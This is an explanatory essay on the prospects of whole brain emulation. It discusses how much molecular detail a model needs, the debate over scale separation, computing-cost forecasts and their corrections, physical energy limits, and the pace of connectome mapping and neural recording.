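In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (2025), Chen, Duque and colleagues found a similar pathway controlling behaviour in young zebrafish. They held each fish in place with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it, so that it sensed it was drifting and tried to swim. In some periods they stopped the stripes from responding to the fish's swimming, so it seemed to make no progress. The fish struggled harder at first, then gave up for tens of seconds. Noradrenaline neurons drove both phases, but only the giving up depended on astroglia, the fish's equivalent of astrocytes. A drug that prevents noradrenaline from activating astroglia reduced the giving up but not the struggling, and so did a drug that blocks the conversion of ATP into adenosine.

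In the third paper, Guttenplan and colleagues reported that signals of this family determine whether fruit fly astrocytes respond to other neurotransmitters. A year later, *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) linked the zebrafish's noradrenaline neurons and astroglia to its response to low oxygen as well.

None of this undermines the point about computing requirements, because the effects take seconds to build up and fade. But a model zebrafish without astroglia would keep struggling when a real one had given up. The harder problem is finding the rule that turns an astrocyte's calcium level into an effect on synapses. Lefton and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether astrocytes respond in proportion to their calcium, switch at a threshold or do something else.

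### Where the detail could stop

Emulation is still possible with all this added chemistry, as long as the list of chemical details it must include ends somewhere. This is the assumption of scale separation, under which the small parts may matter a great deal, provided that a few summary quantities capture all their effects on the larger system.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser as an example of a system that can be simulated without tracking every atom. Vast numbers of atoms in a laser interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can simulate it accurately by tracking how a limited number of patterns of light, called modes, grow and decay. Computers also have a clear level below which detail can be ignored, because their electric currents settle into 0s and 1s. Turbulence is their example of a system without such a level, because its small and large eddies keep affecting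 each other.

Even a turbulent system may be possible to simplify. Engineers use correction terms fitted to experiments to estimate the average drag on a wing without tracking every eddy. An emulation likewise only has to do something the original might have done. But fitted corrections are reliable only in conditions like those of the experiments, and a mind that keeps learning will encounter new conditions.

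Sandberg and Bostrom suggested several places where the brain might have a cut-off. One is the synapse, where a few equations for signals and strengths might replace the chemistry. Another is between single molecules and concentrations. If substances A and B react, a model can calculate the rate as k[A][B], where [A] and [B] are the concentrations and k is a constant, without tracking individual molecules. Neither suggestion is an established fact. The Carboncopies Foundation's notice for a workshop, *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020), still called the existence of a satisfactory cut-off a hypothesis.

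### A layer that nobody designed

In *Your mind will not be uploaded* (Soft Machines, 2014), the physicist Richard Jones argued that there is little reason to expect a brain to have a clean cut-off below which molecular detail can be ignored. He was responding to hopes of uploading in general, not to the roadmap. He compared the brain with the processor in a phone. No two processors are identical atom for atom, and nobody could simulate one at the quantum level, yet engineers can predict its output with near certainty. This is because they designed its transistors with sharp thresholds, so that many different arrangements of atoms give the same 0 or 1. Nobody designed the brain, and Jones saw no reason why evolution should have given it a "digital abstraction layer". The brain's signals also keep changing the hardware that carries them.

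Jones added that living things computed with molecules long before neurons existed. A protein can work as a logic gate because a chemical that binds to it changes its shape, switching its activity on or off. Networks of such proteins let an amoeba adapt its behaviour to its surroundings. Neurons later added fast electrical signals. Jones concluded that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. Specifying a brain's state completely would therefore require knowing the location, number and state of the relevant molecules. An emulation would have to go down to about level 9 or 10, which he thought would take an unattainable amount of computing power.

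Robin Hanson, the economist who had attended the 2007 workshop, replied in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" is his word for emulated people). Evolution does design things, he wrote, and it uses modules and abstractions, such as organs and one main type of muscle. He added that programmable chips also let logic reshape hardware. Bones and lungs work through molecules too, he argued, yet engineers build working replacements for organs without modelling each molecule. His main argument was that a signal processor works badly unless it keeps its signals separate from its many other physical degrees of freedom. An emulator therefore needs to find only the few quantities that carry signals and the rules that connect them. As evidence, he cited the 200,000 people who had artificial ears.

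Jones's argument shows that nothing guarantees a clean layer in the brain, but it doesn't show that the brain lacks one. Spikes look like a partial example, because evolution has produced at least one signal with a sharp threshold. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and the pulse keeps its size along the axon. Synapses are less tidy, because the effect of a spike depends on the chemical state of both cells. Every signal depends on molecules, but that doesn't mean a model has to include every molecule. A chip's logic also depends on electrons, and it can be modeled without tracking each one.

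Hanson's premise is true of devices that engineers design. In the zebrafish, though, astroglia signal with ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. A modeller could easily have left ATP out, assuming it mattered only for the cell's energy supply. The list of quantities that a model needs may still be short, but researchers have to identify them.

The artificial ears are weaker evidence than they seem. Hanson had used the example before, and Timothy B. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, pointed out that nobody makes an artificial ear by scanning and copying a natural one. Engineers already knew how to turn sound into electrical signals and built a device to do it. Nobody has a comparable specification of what a piece of cortex does, and the roadmap's plan is supposed to work without one.

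Lee used protein folding as an example, doubting that computers would be able to predict the shape of an arbitrary folded protein within our lifetimes. Less than ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of a large share of proteins by learning patterns from known structures, without simulating the physics of folding. This supports Hanson's view, since it shows that a molecular process that looks intractable can still have a shortcut. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had measured, and neuroscientists have no similar collection for synapses.

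Hanson also wrote that most people who think emulation is possible expect scans to need substantial chemical resolution. His disagreement with Jones is therefore narrower than the tone of their exchange suggests. They differ largely over whether a model needs only the amounts of each chemical or also the positions and states of particular molecules.

### Noise and stored states

The Brain Preservation Foundation argues that because the brain is so noisy, it is unlikely to rely on individual molecules. This is a reason to model the amounts of molecules rather than track each one.

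Averaging over molecules is accurate when there are many of them. Suppose a patch of membrane has N ion channels, and each is open half the time, independently of the others. On average N/2 channels are open, with a standard deviation of √N/2, so the typical fluctuation is 1/√N of the average. With 10,000 channels, about 5,000 are open, give or take 50, which is 1 per cent of the average, so a modeller can replace them all with one number and lose little accuracy. With four channels, two are open on average, give or take one, which is 50 per cent of the average, and all four are closed one-sixteenth of the time.

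The calculation also depends on the channels being independent. If a neuromodulator makes every channel 5 per cent more likely to open, the average number of open channels rises by 5 per cent, however many channels there are.

Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that some processes in the brain, including some in synaptic spines, involve so few molecules that chance can decide whether a gene switches on or a chain of reactions starts. They would imitate this with a random-number generator. A similar question arose about the Blue Brain Project's simulation of a piece of rat cortex, which used smooth equations for the currents through ion channels. Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute asked whether it also needed to include the random opening of thousands of separate channels. The Brain Preservation Foundation reports that the project's team thought it did not, and that Koch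 and Buice proposed checking this by testing whether the simulation responds to experiments as real tissue does.

A simulation can use random numbers in place of molecular noise, but not in place of molecular differences that store a memory. Imagine that each synapse has ten copies of a protein that can be switched on or off. In synapses that have learned something, eight copies are on, and in the others two are. If one copy in each synapse flips by accident, the counts might become seven and three, which are still easy to tell apart. But if a scan can't detect the protein and the modeller gives every synapse the average value of five, the memory is lost, even though no single molecule was essential to it.

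The argument from noise is a good reason to avoid level 10, where the model tracks every molecule, but not to leave out the number and form of the proteins in a synapse. Including them would take a model to level 7 or 8. The foundation's fallback is that chemical fixation can stop molecular activity within minutes of death and may preserve this detail too, though someone would still have to read it out of the tissue.

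### What neuroscientists think memories are made of

In late 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie ran the poll that Gizmodo described, which they reported in *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of the 312 respondents, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and the names of the other 279 came from the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12 per cent for the first group and 7 per cent for the second, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited replies from uploading enthusiasts. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preserving people in the hope of reviving them later.

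Of the respondents, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. This supports the roadmap's choice of levels. But only 45.6 per cent agreed that scientists could ever read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included its biomolecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed.

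The survey also asked how likely it was that a brain preserved perfectly with fixatives and deep cooling would hold enough information to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The 40 per cent for emulation was also a median. It applies to a copy that reproduces the original animal's memory-based behaviour when researchers have recordings only from other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62 per cent. The median dates by which respondents thought an emulation was as likely as not were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

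Respondents disagreed about how fine a level of detail matters. Most were willing to ignore the atomic features of biomolecules, but a majority thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This is compatible with the 70.5 per cent figure, because memories could consist mainly of synaptic strengths that depend on molecules electron micrographs don't show.

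## Will computers and scanners be good enough in time?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations a second each level of detail would need, then extended past price trends to find when $1 million would buy a computer that fast. At level 5, the electrophysiological model, a human brain would have about 10^15 compartments. Each would need about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, so the total is 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second).

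The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap used two price trends. Processing power per dollar had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers.

| Level | FLOPS needed | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend | Supercomputer trend, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (spiking) | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 (electrophysiology) | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
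| 6 (metabolome) | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 10 (single molecules) | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2119 |

The last column isn't in the roadmap. It corrects what looks like a slip. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula starts from about 10 million FLOPS per dollar in 2008. A $1 million machine for level 4 needs 10^12 FLOPS per dollar, which is five factors of ten more. Five times 3.7 years is 18.5 years, so the date should be 2026. The published dates fit a $100 million machine. (The level 4 figures also contain a smaller error. They list 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOPS, not 10^18. That would add another four to six years.)

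The choice of level matters much more than either slip. Moving from level 4 to level 5 requires 10,000 times as much computing power, which would take 15 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 on the commodity trend. If progress slowed to a factor of ten per decade, the same step would take 40 years. Starting from the 2008 supercomputer price, a $1 million machine would then arrive in about 2058 for level 4, 2098 for level 5 and 2128 for level 6. So if a critic shows that an emulation needs brain chemistry, the estimated date also moves back by decades.

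Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. Their conclusion still holds on the supercomputer trend after the correction. On the commodity trend, it holds only if a project spends $1 billion on computing, which moves the projected date from 2068 to 2049.

### What $1 million buys in 2026

A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At that price, about $2 per chip per hour, $1 million would rent about 57 chips for a year.

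Nvidia rates the H100 at up to about 67 trillion operations a second at 64-bit precision, the precision behind the roadmap's supercomputer figures. Fifty-seven H100s give 3.8 × 10^15 FLOPS, about 1/260 of what level 4 needs. At 16-bit precision the rated speed is about 15 times higher, and the shortfall drops to a factor of 18. Both figures understate the shortfall, because they count one year's rent as the price of a machine that would last several years. At 64 bits, $1 buys about 3,800 million FLOPS. The supercomputer trend predicted 750,000 million and the commodity trend 2,300 million, so the supercomputer trend has failed, even with the corrected date, and the slower commodity trend has been more accurate.

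It isn't clear how much numerical precision a brain model needs. Low precision saves memory, but rounding may erase changes in a synapse that are smaller than the smallest step a number can represent. The 16-bit speed is also a peak for multiplying dense grids of numbers, and an emulation may not reach it because most pairs of neurons in a brain aren't connected. Sandberg and Bostrom worried that the consumer market might push computing in a direction that doesn't suit emulation, and the demand for fast low-precision arithmetic may be an example.

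Counting operations also overlooks the bottleneck of moving data. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that even the simplest model of all the neurons in a human brain would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 of these chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain, so the result was far from an emulation. An early sign of the data bottleneck appears in the roadmap's appendix, where memory per dollar had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years, but the speed of reading it took 18.9 years to improve by the same factor.

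### Where the trend meets physics

No price trend can continue as far as level 10 with ordinary computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules.

If each operation erases just one bit, a level 10 model running in real time would need 10^43 × 3 × 10^−21 = 3 × 10^22 watts, over 100,000 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. On the same assumptions, the minimum for level 5 is 30 watts, not far from what a living brain uses. The minimum is 30 kilowatts for level 6 and 3 gigawatts for level 9, the output of about three large power stations. If an emulation has to go as deep as level 10, as Jones thought it might, faster chips of the usual kind won't help.

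Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer could in principle avoid it by keeping enough information to run its calculations backwards, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that the best reversible circuits still gave off about 100 times more heat than the theoretical minimum. Cooling the machine to 3 kelvin would cut energy use by a factor of 100 at most, and the refrigeration would use energy too. Running the model slowly would reduce the power but not the energy needed for each simulated second. The most promising option is an algorithm that needs far fewer operations, but that would mean the model could leave out most of the molecular detail after all.

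Practical limits are likely to come sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers and put the limit of existing technology between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. Level 5 needs ten times the top of that range. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that Moore's law and similar trends "will presumably break at some point", but they saw no strong reason to expect this just because one technology reaches its limit, since computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits without slowing down. They thought economic causes, such as weaker demand or more expensive factories, were more likely to end the growth.

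### A distribution instead of a date

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with a probability distribution. He simulated 100,000 futures, and for each one the program randomly drew a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also drew an S-shaped growth curve for computing power, fitted to historical data, in which progress eventually levelled off. Serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years and took around 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. The timing of the neuroscience needed to interpret the scans had a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation became possible once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

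In 20 per cent of the futures considered, computers never became powerful enough for emulation. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, with half of the dates falling between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4 per cent before 2040. The overall chance of emulation by 2064 was therefore about 40 per cent. Where emulation did arrive, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

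The results also depend heavily on the growth curve. When Sandberg used a different historical dataset, 51 per cent of the futures never reached emulation. When he used a pure exponential with no levelling off, the median moved later, to 2115, because the exponential followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster growth after 2000. He also assumed that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved, and he called the inputs his own guesses. The model is useful for seeing how one assumption affects another, but it isn't independent evidence for 2064.

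The Brain Preservation Foundation relied on exponential progress more directly in its 2015 reply to Miller. It accepted that emulating a human brain would take decades of heavy spending, like a moon shot, but rejected his suggestion that it could take "thousands or even millions of years". It argued that emulation depends on computing and other information technologies, which have historically improved exponentially. This is a fair answer to objections that assume today's computers, but measurements that have to come from tissue or living animals have improved more slowly, so it applies less to them.

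### From 1,700 synapses to a whole fly

Miller guessed that mapping a human connectome would take centuries. As quoted in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, he pointed out that the best reconstruction at the time contained 1,700 synapses, and that a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied that Miller had described the complexity well but ignored the pace of progress, and that the ratio between the two is what matters. Marcus expected uploads within "a century or two at most", so their guesses overlap.

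PZ Myers, who wrote the blog post, replied that Marcus was treating everything as a matter of counting parts. Myers wrote that sequencing a genome has become cheap, but that this doesn't explain how the genome produces a cell. He is right about emulation as a whole, but mapping the wiring is largely a matter of scale, and on that point Marcus has the stronger argument so far.

The 1,700 synapses came from a block of mouse cortex measuring 1,500 cubic micrometres. By 2025 the MICrONS project, in which the Allen Institute played a leading role, had reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with roughly 500 million synapses, about 300,000 times as many. On a logarithmic scale, that is half the increase Miller described, although people have checked only a small part of the automated tracing. The second half will be far more expensive, because each further factor of ten means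 imaging and checking ten times as much tissue.

Researchers have mapped whole fly nervous systems, as *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes. In 2020 the largest verified fly map covered half a female brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections. In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The work took a decade, and people still spent years verifying and annotating the neurons.

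A human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. At the same resolution, a human brain would require about 600 trillion images. Januszewski and Jain, who work on connectomes at Google, write that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach".

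### The price of a mouse

The next large step would be a whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons. Schons reports the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimates for such a project. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreaders would then correct the automated tracing for another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The whole project could take 17 years. Proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the cost, so the total depends almost entirely on how much of it can be automated.

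Schons thinks this has become realistic, and that a project could now map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on three advances:

- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can resolve the connections.
- Protein barcodes give neurons different colours, which makes it easier to match up broken fragments.
- PATHFINDER, a system from Google, automates much of the tracing and can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

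At PATHFINDER's rate, a mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres would still take about 7 million hours, though many machines could share the work. The $100 million is a projection and comes to less than $1.50 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Even at $1 it would cost $86 billion, far more than the budgets in Sandberg's model, which covered only computing.

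### Data as the bottleneck

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding for large automated scanning facilities to be the factors most likely to hold emulation back. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms. They were writing partly to attract funding for collecting such data, but evidence from the worm *C. elegans* supports their conclusion. As Schons notes, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Researchers have had enough computing power for a simple model of the worm for about as long as they have known its wiring, yet nobody has produced an accurate emulation. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when the worm is held still, and less than a third when it can move.

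The 2008 forecast may still prove right for human brains, since no project has got far enough for computing power to stop it. Memory and the links between chips already limit simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain. But the roadmap's price trends can't show when the missing biological data will be available. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. By Schons's figures, researchers can now record about a million cells 20 times a second, while a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second. At fivefold growth per decade, closing the gap would take about 85 years for a human brain and about 40 for a mouse brain.

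An emulation might not need a recording of every neuron. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of the wiring to stay ahead of recordings of single cells. Modellers would then have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain described a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and wiring of the same larval zebrafish, which should help researchers learn to predict one from the other. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for emulating a zebrafish or a fly, and probably a few decades for a human.
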